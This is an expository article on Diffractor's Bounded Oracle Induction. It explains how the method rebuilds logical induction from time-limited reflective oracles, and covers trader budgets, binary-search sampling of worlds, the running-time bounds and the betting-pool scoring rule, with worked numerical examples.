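# Diffractor's Bounded Oracle Induction and its relation to logical induction

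## Logical induction and reflective oracles

Oracle induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it on 28 November 2018 in a post titled *Bounded Oracle Induction*, with a companion post for the proofs. It rebuilds logical induction, an earlier algorithm for the same task, out of a time-limited reflective oracle, which is a device that answers questions about what programs will output, where those programs may consult the same device. Both ideas rest on fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that an adjustment process leaves some point unchanged. Logical induction uses Brouwer's theorem and reflective oracles use Kakutani's, of which Brouwer's is a special case, so Diffractor thought it possible that someone could have discovered logical induction through reflective oracles. The most obvious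 translation gave no new insight, so Diffractor redeveloped the algorithm from scratch using the oracle.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Before calculating the 87,653rd digit of π, a sensible person would give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. No observation of the outside world bears on the claim, and anyone with a computer could settle it. Assigning it 10% violates standard probability theory. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and whatever a statement implies must be at least as probable as the statement itself. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed suspending this rule until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

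*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a stock market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share. The share pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day *n* is the market's probability for the sentence on that day.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes more theorems each day. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A world is an assignment of true or false to every statement, and can be written as a string of bits. A world is plausible on day *n* if it assigns true to every theorem published so far and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds contain contradictions that no proof has yet exposed, and the deductive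 process rules these worlds out over time.

The market's opponents are traders, programs that each produce an order to buy and sell shares every day. Only traders whose running time grows at most polynomially with *n* are considered. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and a stricter limit would give a weaker reasoner that runs faster. Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of another at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. In a world where only the first sentence is true, the trade is worth 3 − 0.60 = 2.40 dollars. In a world where only the second is true, it is worth −2 − 0.60 = −2.60 dollars. Until the deductive process rules out one of these worlds, both figures count as possible values of the trader's holdings.

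A trader exploits the market if the set of all such values, over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible losses then stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. It would risk a finite sum up to the day the theorem appeared, and after that it would be 50 cents richer every day. A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pay out. For example, the axioms might prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, and a trader might buy 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the purchase is worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, but it cost only 5. A trader who could repeat that purchase forever would exploit the market without ever learning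 which of the two is true.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This condition, called the logical induction criterion, forces the price of each sentence to converge, because if a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the criterion also forces the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" towards 10 cents for large *n*, since a trader could profit from any lasting bias. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the criterion to the classical "Dutch book" argument, which holds that a rational person's betting odds should not permit a guaranteed loss. They weaken this requirement by considering only guaranteed losses that an efficient algorithm could find.

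### The algorithm

The proof that a computable market can meet the criterion constructs one in three steps, each of which has a counterpart in oracle induction.

The construction begins by giving each trader a budget, a cap of *b* dollars on its losses. If the trader's holdings have already fallen to −*b* in some world that was plausible at the time, the algorithm cancels its trades from then on. Otherwise it shrinks the day's trade just enough to keep the trader's losses within the cap in every plausible world. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars, and in some plausible world the trader is already down 7 and stands to lose another 6 today. Only 3 dollars of the budget remain, so the algorithm halves the order, or cuts it further if another plausible world requires it. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to alter its trades,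 and the trader still exploits the market under that budget.

The next step combines all the budgeted traders into a weighted mixture called the supertrader. One can list every polynomial-time trader by pairing every program with every polynomial, running the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows, and substituting "no trade" if it has not finished. Trader number *k* with budget *b* enters the mixture with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and only from day *k* onwards. Each component can lose at most *b* dollars times its weight, so the supertrader can lose at most 2 dollars across all traders and budgets. If one budgeted trader makes unbounded gains, the supertrader receives a fixed fraction of them, less at most 2 dollars, and so also exploits the market. Preventing the supertrader from exploiting the market therefore prevents every trader from doing so.

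The last step is to find prices at which the supertrader gains almost nothing in any world. The algorithm has to compute the day's prices in response to the supertrader's order, which depends on those same prices. It can use a rule that takes a list of candidate prices, adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the supertrader would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding share counts to prices looks odd, but it works. At a fixed point of this rule, any sentence the supertrader still buys must already be priced at 1 dollar, or the rule would have raised its price. Likewise, any sentence it still sells must be priced at 0. The supertrader therefore can't profit in any world, because it buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0.

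The fixed point comes from Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube (of any finite dimension) to itself has a fixed point. The possible prices of finitely many sentences form such a cube. Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The adjustment rule then sends every price below 50 cents up to 1 dollar and every other price down to 0, so no price is fixed. If the trader instead buys 0.5 − *p* shares at price *p*, it makes no trade at 50 cents, so that price is fixed. The traders of logical induction may therefore use only strategies that vary continuously with prices, built from prices and rational numbers by operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. This can be read as a limit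 on precision, since a small enough change in prices makes almost no difference to what a trader does.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm approximates it by searching through all lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the supertrader's gain on day *n* to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Those gains add up to less than 1 dollar over all time. The supertrader therefore does not exploit the market, so no polynomial-time trader does, and the market is a logical inductor. The market can also price self-referential sentences. If each sentence asserts that its own price on day *n* will be below 80 cents, the price converges so closely to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

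None of this is practical, because the search is brute force and there is no computable way to predict how long the market will take to become confident of a given theorem. A trader's program runs without seeing the day's prices. It outputs a formula, which the market evaluates at one list of candidate prices after another. In Diffractor's later oracle induction, the trader can query the oracle directly about the current probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate formula.

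### Universal inductors

The adjustment rule treats each sentence's price separately, so the prices on any given day can be inconsistent. For example, a sentence and its negation might both cost 60 cents. The logical induction criterion guarantees a probability distribution over worlds only in the limit.

A universal inductor is a logical inductor whose probabilities on every day form a distribution over infinite strings of bits, with "the *n*th bit is a 1" as its *n*th basic statement. For every finite string, one can compute the probability that the infinite string begins with it. The inductor runs with an empty deductive process and never learns any of the bits, which makes it adaptable to any theory. One fixes an efficient translation between bits and the sentences of, say, Peano arithmetic or set theory, conditions the distribution on the bits that correspond to proven theorems, and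 reads off the probabilities of the other sentences. The result is a logical inductor for the chosen theory, because logical inductors remain logical inductors under this kind of conditioning.

This construction uses the same supertrader as before and changes only the space of prices. On each day, let *L* be the position of the most distant bit that any trader has mentioned. The distributions over strings of *L* bits form a simplex with 2ᴸ corners, one for each string. If *L* is 2, for example, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the simplex is a tetrahedron. Bits beyond *L* each get a probability of one half. The adjustment rule moves a point in the simplex in the direction of the supertrader's net purchases and, if it lands outside, returns it to the nearest point within. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem again gives a fixed point. At a fixed point in the interior, there is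 no net trade. At a fixed point on the boundary, one can reinterpret the trade as consisting entirely of sales of strings whose price is 0, though this takes some work to prove. Such sales cannot make money in any world. The oracle inductor's probabilities on each day are also a distribution over strings of bits.

### Reflective oracles

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of bits by combining all computable hypotheses about its source, giving more weight to simpler ones. It does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but no program can carry it out.

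The second of those facts causes trouble when the source of the bits contains a Solomonoff inductor. The performance guarantee covers computable environments, and an environment containing an uncomputable predictor is not one of them. The inductor cannot form an adequate hypothesis about a world that includes itself or others of its kind. A summary of work on reflective oracles in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015) begins with this problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) approaches a similar difficulty from game theory, where the description of a game lists its players separately from their surroundings, although real players are part of the environment, just as rocks and clouds are. Modelling both the players and their surroundings as ordinary programs fails, because a program can consult any predictor of its behaviour and then do something else.

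A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering a slightly less exact question. A query consists of a program and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if it outputs 1 with probability less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. The program may flip coins and query the same oracle, including about itself.

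Suppose a program tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the correct answer is 1 with certainty, which contradicts the value of *q*. When *q* is above one half, the correct answer is 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. The only solution is *q* = 1/2, where the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and the definition allows the oracle to randomize. No oracle could exist if the definition didn't allow this. The solution is the same as in the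 game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

The sentence about its own price raises the same difficulty. Logical induction avoids it by banning traders that jump from buying to selling. Programs that query an oracle are allowed to jump, and the oracle handles this by randomizing its answers. For the contrary program, the correct answer as a function of *q* is 1 when *q* is below one half, 0 when it is above, and anything from 0 to 1 when it is exactly one half. This is not an ordinary function, because it has a whole interval of values at one half. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point for maps that assign a set of values to each point, provided the sets are convex and non-empty and the graph is closed. Applied to all possible queries at once, it yields an oracle that is right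 about every program simultaneously.

An early version of the oracle gave useful answers only about programs that halt with probability one however the oracle behaves. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, Benya_Fallenstein (2015) removed that restriction and allowed queries about programs with longer outputs. Cole Wyeth later commented there that the usual way of applying Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many queries requires a notion of distance on the space of oracles. This requirement holds because there are only countably many queries. Fallenstein wanted the new version for a variant of AIXI that could reason about universes containing other copies of itself. AIXI is an idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff induction. Research on agents that must predict one another has continued, for example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025).

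### Adding a time limit

A full reflective oracle answers questions about programs of any running time. Diffractor needed a resource-limited oracle to get closer to logical induction, whose traders run in polynomial time, and had described one in June 2018 in *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*.

The natural way to set the limit, attaching a number *n* to each query and requiring accuracy only about programs that finish within some polynomial in *n* steps, fails because each query in a chain can use a larger *n* than the last. Let A be a program that runs for an enormous but finite time. Diffractor's example is a six-state busy beaver, the machine of its size that runs longest before halting. Define a second program that, given *n*, simulates A for *n* steps. If A halts, the second program outputs A's result. If not, it asks the oracle what the second program itself would output given 2ⁿ,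 and repeats the answer. Simulating *n* steps takes on the order of *n* log *n* time and writing down 2ⁿ takes on the order of *n*, so each run is well within the limit and the oracle must be accurate about it. But the number of simulated steps grows exponentially at every link. If the first link simulates 10 steps, the next simulates 1,024 and the one after that 2¹⁰²⁴. Eventually a link simulates A until it halts, and every earlier link repeats the result. An oracle that met this specification would therefore reveal the output of every halting program, however long it runs.

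Diffractor fixes this by imposing one shared limit, set by the starting program, on the whole chain of queries. No query may carry a larger number than the query that led to it. The oracle must answer accurately only about programs that keep their running time and query length within the limit and that query only programs that do the same. Its answers about any other program can be arbitrary. This is a bounded reflective oracle, and Diffractor describes such oracles as explicitly computable, unlike Solomonoff induction.

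According to one of the post's two theorems, a bounded reflective oracle is still powerful enough to replace nondeterminism, the hypothetical ability to guess a solution and then only check it. Coin flips replace the guess, and a single query to the oracle tests whether the checking program accepts with probability above a small threshold. Suppose a logical formula has 3 variables and exactly one assignment satisfies it. Random flips find that assignment with probability 1/8, so a query with threshold 1/16 returns 1. For an unsatisfiable formula the probability is 0, so the query returns 0. With polynomial limits, this covers all of NP, which includes thousands of practical search and scheduling problems with no known fast algorithm. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses this method to check whether a trader's bet is satisfiable.

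The other theorem states that a program with a time limit and a matching oracle can do whatever an ordinary program can do in a comparable amount of memory, even if the ordinary program would need exponentially longer. Diffractor compares the method to a line of people working on one sheet of paper. Each program in the chain carries the computation forward by a fixed number of steps, writes the state of the memory into a query about the next program, and outputs the answer it gets. No program runs for long and no query exceeds the size of the memory, but the chain can be as long as the computation requires. The last program just outputs the result, so the oracle must be right about it, and therefore about the program before it, and so on back to the first.

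Diffractor called these results "super-preliminary", the product of about two hours' work. One commenter understood everything except the proof of the theorem about memory, "which seems unclear", and wanted an upper bound on what the oracles can compute. They also thought the proof that such oracles exist was not rigorous and should be fixed first, though they expected it to work. Another comment on *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* included a request for clear formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

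The complaint about existence is fair, since the post's argument is little more than that there are finitely many queries of a given length and an equilibrium therefore exists. This objection also matters most for oracle induction, which cannot run without the oracle. The standard argument seems to fill the gap. Suppose every program is cut off at the shared limit and a timeout counts as an output of 0. Then only finitely many queries matter, and each program's probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it varies continuously with them. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies in its simplest, finite-dimensional form. An oracle that is accurate about all the truncated programs is also accurate about those that finish in time.

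## How the oracle inductor computes its probabilities

On day *t*, the oracle inductor (OI) is a randomized program, OI(*t*), that queries a bounded reflective oracle and outputs a single world, written as a string of bits. The algorithm for logical induction instead outputs a list of prices each day. The market's probability for a statement is the chance that a run of OI(*t*) outputs a world where the statement is true. The oracle can compare that chance with any threshold, so anyone with access to the oracle can find the probability to whatever precision they need.

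OI(*t*) needs these probabilities too, because it samples from its own distribution after adjusting it for a trader's bet. It therefore queries the oracle about programs that run OI(*t*). It does this by writing its own source code into a query and getting back a single bit. Since it never runs a copy of itself, there is no infinite regress.

Four quantities control the program on each day. The designer chooses two of them, *f* and *l*, which must both increase and always exceed *t*. The other two follow from these.

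| Quantity | Meaning | Value on day 10 if *f*(*t*) = *t*² and *l*(*t*) = 2*t* |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*t*) | Number of steps a trader may run | 100 |
| *l*(*t*) | Number of bits in each world | 20 |
| *d*(*t*) = *l*(*t*) + ⌈log₂ *l*(*t*)⌉ + 2*t* + 7 | Rounds of binary search for each probability | 52 |
| δ(*t*) = 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾ | Share of the distribution that is uniform | 1/8,192 |

### One run of the program

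With probability δ(*t*), OI(*t*) outputs *l*(*t*) random bits and stops. Although δ(*t*) halves every day, this step gives every world a positive probability. On day 10, every world has a probability of at least 2⁻³³.

Otherwise, OI draws a trader and a budget at random. For the trader, it flips *f*(*t*) coins and reads the results as the bits of a program. A program that runs for only *f*(*t*) steps can't read beyond those bits, and any bits after its end make no difference, so OI draws a given program of *k* bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Short programs therefore get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, whereas in logical induction a trader's weight depends on its place in an arbitrary list. For the budget, OI flips a coin until it comes up tails, so a budget of *b* dollars has probability 2⁻ᵇ. The resulting mixture of budgeted traders is the supertrader. The universal predictor in Kusum's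 *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) has a similar structure but no time limits or budgets. It weights every oracle program by the length of its shortest description, and is itself one of the predictors it has to match.

OI then checks whether the trader has exceeded its budget. If not, OI runs the trader, which outputs a constraint *B*, a true-or-false formula over the bits of a world. For example, *B* might be "bit 3 is 1" or "bits 1 and 2 differ". Finally, OI samples a world from its own distribution, conditioned on *B* being true. A bet on *B* moves probability towards the worlds where *B* holds, in proportion to the trader's weight, without changing the odds of those worlds relative to each other.

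The program samples the world one bit at a time. Suppose there are two bits, the market gives the worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trader's constraint is "at least one bit is 1". The constraint has a probability of 0.6, and the worlds that satisfy it and begin with 1 have a total probability of 0.3, so OI makes the first bit 1 with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. If the first bit is 0, the second must be 1. If the first bit is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. OI therefore outputs 01 half the time, 10 a third of the time and 11 a sixth of the time, which are exactly the market's probabilities conditional on the constraint.

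OI computes its probabilities with two subroutines. The first is the one-query test of whether a formula can be satisfied, with a threshold of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, where *n* is the highest bit number in the formula. OI runs this test on both possible values of each bit. If only one value is compatible with the constraint and the bits so far, OI outputs that value.

If both values are possible, OI estimates the two probabilities in the ratio by binary search. It asks the oracle whether the probability of the formula is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer. It continues for *d*(*t*) rounds and takes the midpoint of the remaining interval. If a threshold equals the probability exactly, the oracle may answer at random, but the search still closes in on the probability because it is an endpoint of both halves.

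The satisfiability test is needed because the search returns the middle of its last interval, which is slightly more than zero even for an impossible formula, whose probability is zero. Without the test, OI would occasionally output a world that violates the constraint.

For possible worlds, the error is small because the search is so deep. On day 10 the last interval is 2⁻⁵² wide, and even the least likely world has a probability more than 500,000 times that width. Diffractor's companion post shows that the errors over all 20 bits change any world's conditional probability by at most about one part in 4,000, and this bound halves each day. The bound depends on the uniform share, because without it some worlds might have probabilities smaller than the interval's width, too small for the search to measure.

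A run on day 10 makes at most about 2,100 queries to choose the 20 bits, plus a few for the trader and its budget. An outsider needs only 52 queries to learn the market's probability for one formula.

### Budgets and the null constraint

In some cases OI replaces the trader's bet with the null constraint, which every world satisfies. Conditioning on it changes nothing, so OI samples from its own distribution as it stands. This happens if:

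- the trader has not finished after *f*(*t*) steps;
- it makes a forbidden query;
- no world satisfies its constraint;
- it may have gone over its budget.

A trader can also output the null constraint deliberately, if it doesn't want to bet that day.

A trader may query only the market's probability, on the current day or an earlier one, for a formula over the first *l*(*t*) bits. This prevents traders from querying programs that take longer to run than the oracle can handle. If a trader's constraint includes bits beyond *l*(*t*), OI deletes them from the formula before testing whether it can be satisfied.

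The budget check uses another randomized program, which picks one of the *t* − 1 earlier days and a world at random. It outputs 0 if the deductive process had ruled out that world by that day. Otherwise it adds up the trader's gains and losses in that world up to that day, rounding search errors against the trader. If the total is below −*b* + 1, the program outputs 1. The margin of 1 dollar is there because a trader can lose at most 1 dollar a day.

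OI makes a single query about this program, with a threshold low enough to detect even one bad combination of day and world. On day 3, with *l*(*t*) = 2*t*, there are two earlier days and at most 16 worlds on each. The program picks each combination with probability at least 1/32, so a threshold of 1/64 distinguishes at least one bad combination from none. A direct check would have to go through every combination, and their number grows exponentially with *l*.

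Logical induction shrinks a trade that would break the budget, while OI either allows the trade in full or cancels it. OI also recalculates the value of old bets each day, using the current search depth, so its record of a trader's past becomes more accurate over time.

The deductive process affects OI's probabilities only through this check. Suppose a trader with a budget of 5 dollars bets on the same statement every day. In worlds where the statement is false, it loses 1 dollar a day, so if nobody proves the statement, the check stops the trader after five days. But if the deductive process publishes a proof on day 3, worlds where the statement is false are no longer plausible. The trader's worst recorded loss stays at 2 dollars, so it can keep betting forever. A trader that bets against the statement every day now loses money in every plausible world, and the check soon removes it, leaving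 traders that accept the theorem to set its probability.

### A market with one bit

OI's distribution is defined in terms of itself. We can see what distribution would satisfy this definition by using a world with a single bit. Let δ be 1/16, its value on day 1, and ignore the rounding in the binary search.

Suppose traders with a total weight of 1/4 always bet that the bit is 1 and all the others abstain. Let *p* be the probability that OI outputs 1. The uniform share outputs 1 half the time, the traders who bet on 1 output it every time, and those who abstain output it with probability *p*. Therefore

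*p* = 1/16 × 1/2 + 15/16 × (1/4 + 3/4 × *p*),

which gives *p* = 17/19, or about 89%. The traders who abstain only copy the price, so they have no effect on where it settles. If we leave them out, the rest of the distribution has a weight of 19/64, of which 17/64 goes to 1.

Now suppose that traders with a weight of 1/8 stop abstaining and always bet on 0. The equation becomes

*p* = 1/16 × 1/2 + 15/16 × (1/4 + 5/8 × *p*),

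and *p* falls to 34/53, or about 64%.

If nobody bets, *p* is 1/2 only because of the uniform share. Without that share, the equation would be *p* = *p*, which any price satisfies.

A reflective oracle's answers determine what OI outputs, and those answers must be correct about programs that run OI. OI can therefore output only probabilities that satisfy these equations, even though it never solves them.

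### Traders that jump

So far the traders have ignored the price. Suppose instead that the traders with weight 1/4 bet on 1 only if its price is below 1/2, and abstain otherwise. They make one query, asking whether OI outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and bet if the answer is 0. The traders with weight 1/8 still always bet on 0.

If the price-sensitive traders never bet, the price of 1 is 4/23 (about 17%), which is below 1/2, so they should bet. If they always bet, the price is 34/53 as before, which is above 1/2, so they should abstain. Neither case is consistent, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues ban such strategies.

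But if the oracle answers 0 exactly half the time, the traders bet on half of OI's runs. Their average weight on 1 is then 1/8, which matches the weight on 0, so the price is exactly 1/2. The oracle is allowed to answer at random at that price, so answering 0 half the time is consistent with it. The program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts has the same solution.

The oracle must randomize separately for every query, as Fallenstein and colleagues assume and Kusum's definition also requires. If it flipped one coin and reused the result, the traders would either always bet or never bet, and the price would be wrong in both cases.

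The oracle doesn't always need to answer 0 and 1 equally often. If we remove the traders who bet on 0, the only consistent price is still 1/2, but the price-sensitive traders must never bet, since any bet from them would push the price above 1/2. The oracle therefore has to answer 1 every time, which the definition also permits at the threshold.

There can also be several solutions. Suppose the traders with weight 1/4 bet on 1 if its price is above 1/2 and on 0 if it is below, while everyone else abstains. Prices of 17/19 and 2/19 are both self-consistent, and so is 1/2 if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability. The definition of a reflective oracle allows all three, so OI's probabilities can depend on which oracle it uses. Similarly, Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

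This is why traders in oracle induction don't have to output a continuous trading formula. Traders in logical induction do, which complicates the proof that prices converge. The trader in that proof buys when the price is below one level and sells when it is above another, but it has to increase its order gradually, not abruptly, as the price moves past either level.

An OI trader can use the abrupt version because it queries the price while it runs, then outputs an ordinary constraint that contains no prices. Its probability of betting still varies continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities. The discontinuity is in the oracle's answers, where Kakutani's theorem allows it.

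### How strong the oracle must be

This works only if the oracle is accurate about every program that OI and the traders query it about. A bounded reflective oracle is accurate only up to a limit, so the limit has to be high enough to cover all of these programs.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* allows a program to query a bounded oracle about any program whose limit is no higher than its own. OI and its traders can therefore query each other, as long as they all keep within the same limit. If the limit had to fall with each query, a trader couldn't consult the market, because the market runs the trader.

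Diffractor finds the limit by adding up the running times. The search depth *d* is of the same order as *l*, since *l* exceeds *t*. A binary search has about *l* rounds, and each round writes a number of about *l* bits, so the search takes on the order of *l*² steps. Sampling a world requires such searches for each of its *l* bits, which takes *l*³ steps. OI also writes out the trader's constraint each time, which adds *lf* steps. Simulating the trader takes *f* log *f* steps.

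The budget check is the other large cost. It adds up to *t* fractions, one for each past day. Their numerators and denominators get longer with each addition and can reach about *tl* digits, so multiplying them by the usual school method takes *t*²*l*² steps, or *t*³*l*² for the whole sum. The oracle must therefore handle programs with a running time of order

*l*³ + *t*³*l*² + *lf* + *f* log *f*.

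With *f*(*t*) = *t*² and *l*(*t*) = 2*t*, which meet the conditions from day 2 onwards, the four terms are of order *t*³, *t*⁵, *t*³ and *t*² log *t*. The total is of order *t*⁵, nearly all of it from the budget check. On day 10, ignoring constant factors, the check contributes 400,000 steps and the next largest term contributes 8,000. If traders get so much more time that *f* grows faster than *t*⁴, the *lf* term becomes larger than the budget check.

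Garrabrant and colleagues give no comparable figure for logical induction. They say their algorithm's running time is underspecified because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and candidate prices.

Diffractor's *t*⁵ figure includes the time needed to write a query but counts the oracle's answer as a single step. A real computer running OI would also need time to compute those answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no program can compute the answers of a full reflective oracle. It also proves that one such oracle is limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers without ever indicating how close they are.

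A bounded oracle is computable because only finitely many queries matter. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite set of queries into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answer probabilities. If there are *m* queries and each program makes at most *c* calls to the oracle, the game has *m*(2*c* + 1) players. But the number of possible queries doubles with every extra bit of length, so the game soon becomes too large to solve in practice. OI is therefore no more practical than the brute-force search in logical induction.

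## How bets are scored and why no time-limited trader can exploit the market

The oracle inductor scores its traders with a simple betting game. Each day, every trader stakes 1 dollar and spreads it over the possible worlds, putting a fraction *T*(*x*) on world *x*. The fractions add up to 1, so *T* is a probability distribution, like the market's own distribution *P*. If the true world is *x*, the trader receives *T*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) dollars. It gains in worlds to which it gives more probability than the market does, and loses in worlds to which it gives less. After *t* days, its total in world *x* is

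−*t* + *T*₁(*x*)/*P*₁(*x*) + … + *T*ₜ(*x*)/*P*ₜ(*x*).

Nobody ever learns the whole of the true world, so exploitation depends, as in logical induction, on the totals in all plausible worlds.

A trader outputs a constraint *B*, and its bet *T* is *P* conditioned on *B*. In the two-bit market described earlier, the constraint "at least one bit is 1" has probability 0.6, so betting on it puts 1/0.6 = 5/3 times the market's probability on each of the worlds 01, 10 and 11. The trader receives about 1.67 dollars in any of those worlds and nothing in 00. A trader that outputs the null constraint copies the market and gets its dollar back in every world. If a trader chooses its constraint at random, its bet is the average of the corresponding distributions.

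Racecourse betting pools use much the same rule. Apart from the small uniform share, *P* is a weighted average of the traders' distributions, so the payoff in effect collects every trader's stake and divides the pool in proportion to how much each trader contributed to the probability *P* gives the true world. A pool can't pay out more than it takes in, and the proof that no trader can exploit the market depends on this.

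### Bets and shares

Conditioning *P* on *B* multiplies the probability of every world that satisfies *B* by 1/*P*(*B*), so the bet pays 1/*P*(*B*) dollars if *B* is true and nothing otherwise. Spending 1 dollar on shares of *B* has the same result. If *P*(*B*) is 0.25, the dollar buys four shares, and the trader gains 3 dollars if *B* is true and loses 1 dollar otherwise.

For a smaller trade, the trader puts part of its dollar on the null constraint. *Bounded Oracle Induction* gives these conversions, shown here for *P*(*B*) = 0.25:

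| Trade in shares | Equivalent bet | Result if *B* is true | Result if *B* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 1 dollar on *B* | 1 on *P* given *B* | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| Buy one share of *B* | 0.25 on *P* given *B*, 0.75 on *P* | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Sell one share of *B* | 0.75 on *P* given not-*B*, 0.25 on *P* | −0.75 | +0.25 |

In the last row, if *B* is false, the 0.75 on not-*B* pays 0.75/0.75 = 1 dollar and the 0.25 on *P* pays 0.25. The total is 1.25 dollars, a gain of 0.25, which is what the seller of a share keeps. If *B* is true, only the 0.25 comes back, a loss of 0.75. In general, selling one share of *B* means putting *P*(not-*B*) on *P* conditioned on not-*B*. This is the same trade as buying one share of not-*B*, because *P* is a distribution and the two prices add up to 1. In the original logical induction algorithm, the prices might not add up to 1 on a given day, so the two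 trades could differ.

For a larger order, the trader adds up *P*(*B*) of the dollar for each share it buys and 1 − *P*(*B*) for each share it sells. The total is what it would lose if every share it bought turned out worthless and every share it sold had to pay out. This method therefore converts a logical-induction trade into a bet only if that worst-case loss is at most 1 dollar. Buying 3 shares at 40 cents and selling 2 at 30 cents would use 3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.70 = 2.60 dollars, which is too much, but a third of that order would fit.

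The limit exists because *T*(*x*) can't be negative, so no bet can lose more than its stake in any world, even one that the deductive process has ruled out. When "A or B" is a theorem, the earlier order for 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents loses 5 dollars in the implausible worlds where A and B are both false. The trader has to cut the order to 2 shares of each, which cost 1 dollar and still gain at least 1 dollar in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, repeating this smaller order would exploit the market too.

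The extreme worst case can overstate the risk because it adds up losses that can't occur together. Five shares of *B* and five of not-*B* count as a possible loss of 5 dollars, although holding both carries no risk. A trader can avoid this by cancelling such pairs before it converts the order.

A trader in logical induction only has to write its formula in polynomial time, but an OI trader also has to evaluate it, which can take far longer. For example, a formula that squares a number 20 times takes only 20 instructions to write, but the result has about a million times as many digits. However, an OI trader can make bets that would be too long to write as orders for shares. If it flips a coin for each of 20 bits and bets on the resulting string, it has effectively bought shares in more than a million worlds.

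### Why the game does not reward honest reporting

Suppose a trader assigns a probability of 0.6 to a bit being 1, and the market's price is 0.5. If it bets the whole dollar on 1, its expected return is 0.6 × 2 = 1.20 dollars. If it bets its belief, with 60 cents on 1 and 40 cents on 0, it receives either 1.20 or 0.80 dollars, and its expected return is 0.6 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 1.04 dollars, so it does better by exaggerating. The expected return is an average of the ratios between the trader's probabilities and the market's, weighted by *T*(*x*), so the best bet puts everything on the world with the highest ratio.

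Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The payoff *T*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) is not proper, but its logarithm is. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, uses the same ratio to test a hypothesis *P*. Someone bets against *P*, and the factor by which their money grows measures the evidence against it. Shafer's bettor stakes all their current money on each new bet, so the factors multiply, and long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm, which is highest when people bet their beliefs. In the example above, the honest bettor's money would grow by about 2% a round in the long run, while someone who always staked everything on 1 would be ruined the first time the bit was 0. An OI trader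 stakes a fresh dollar every day, so its winnings add up instead of multiplying, and exaggerating still raises its expected winnings.

Honest bets don't always reward accuracy either. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a market prices three outcomes at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, but their true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. A forecast of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 is closer to the truth than the market's prices are, as measured by squared error. But a forecaster who spreads a dollar in those proportions gets back 72 cents on average. Honest betting makes money on average if the forecaster beats the market on the logarithmic score, because the logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus 1.

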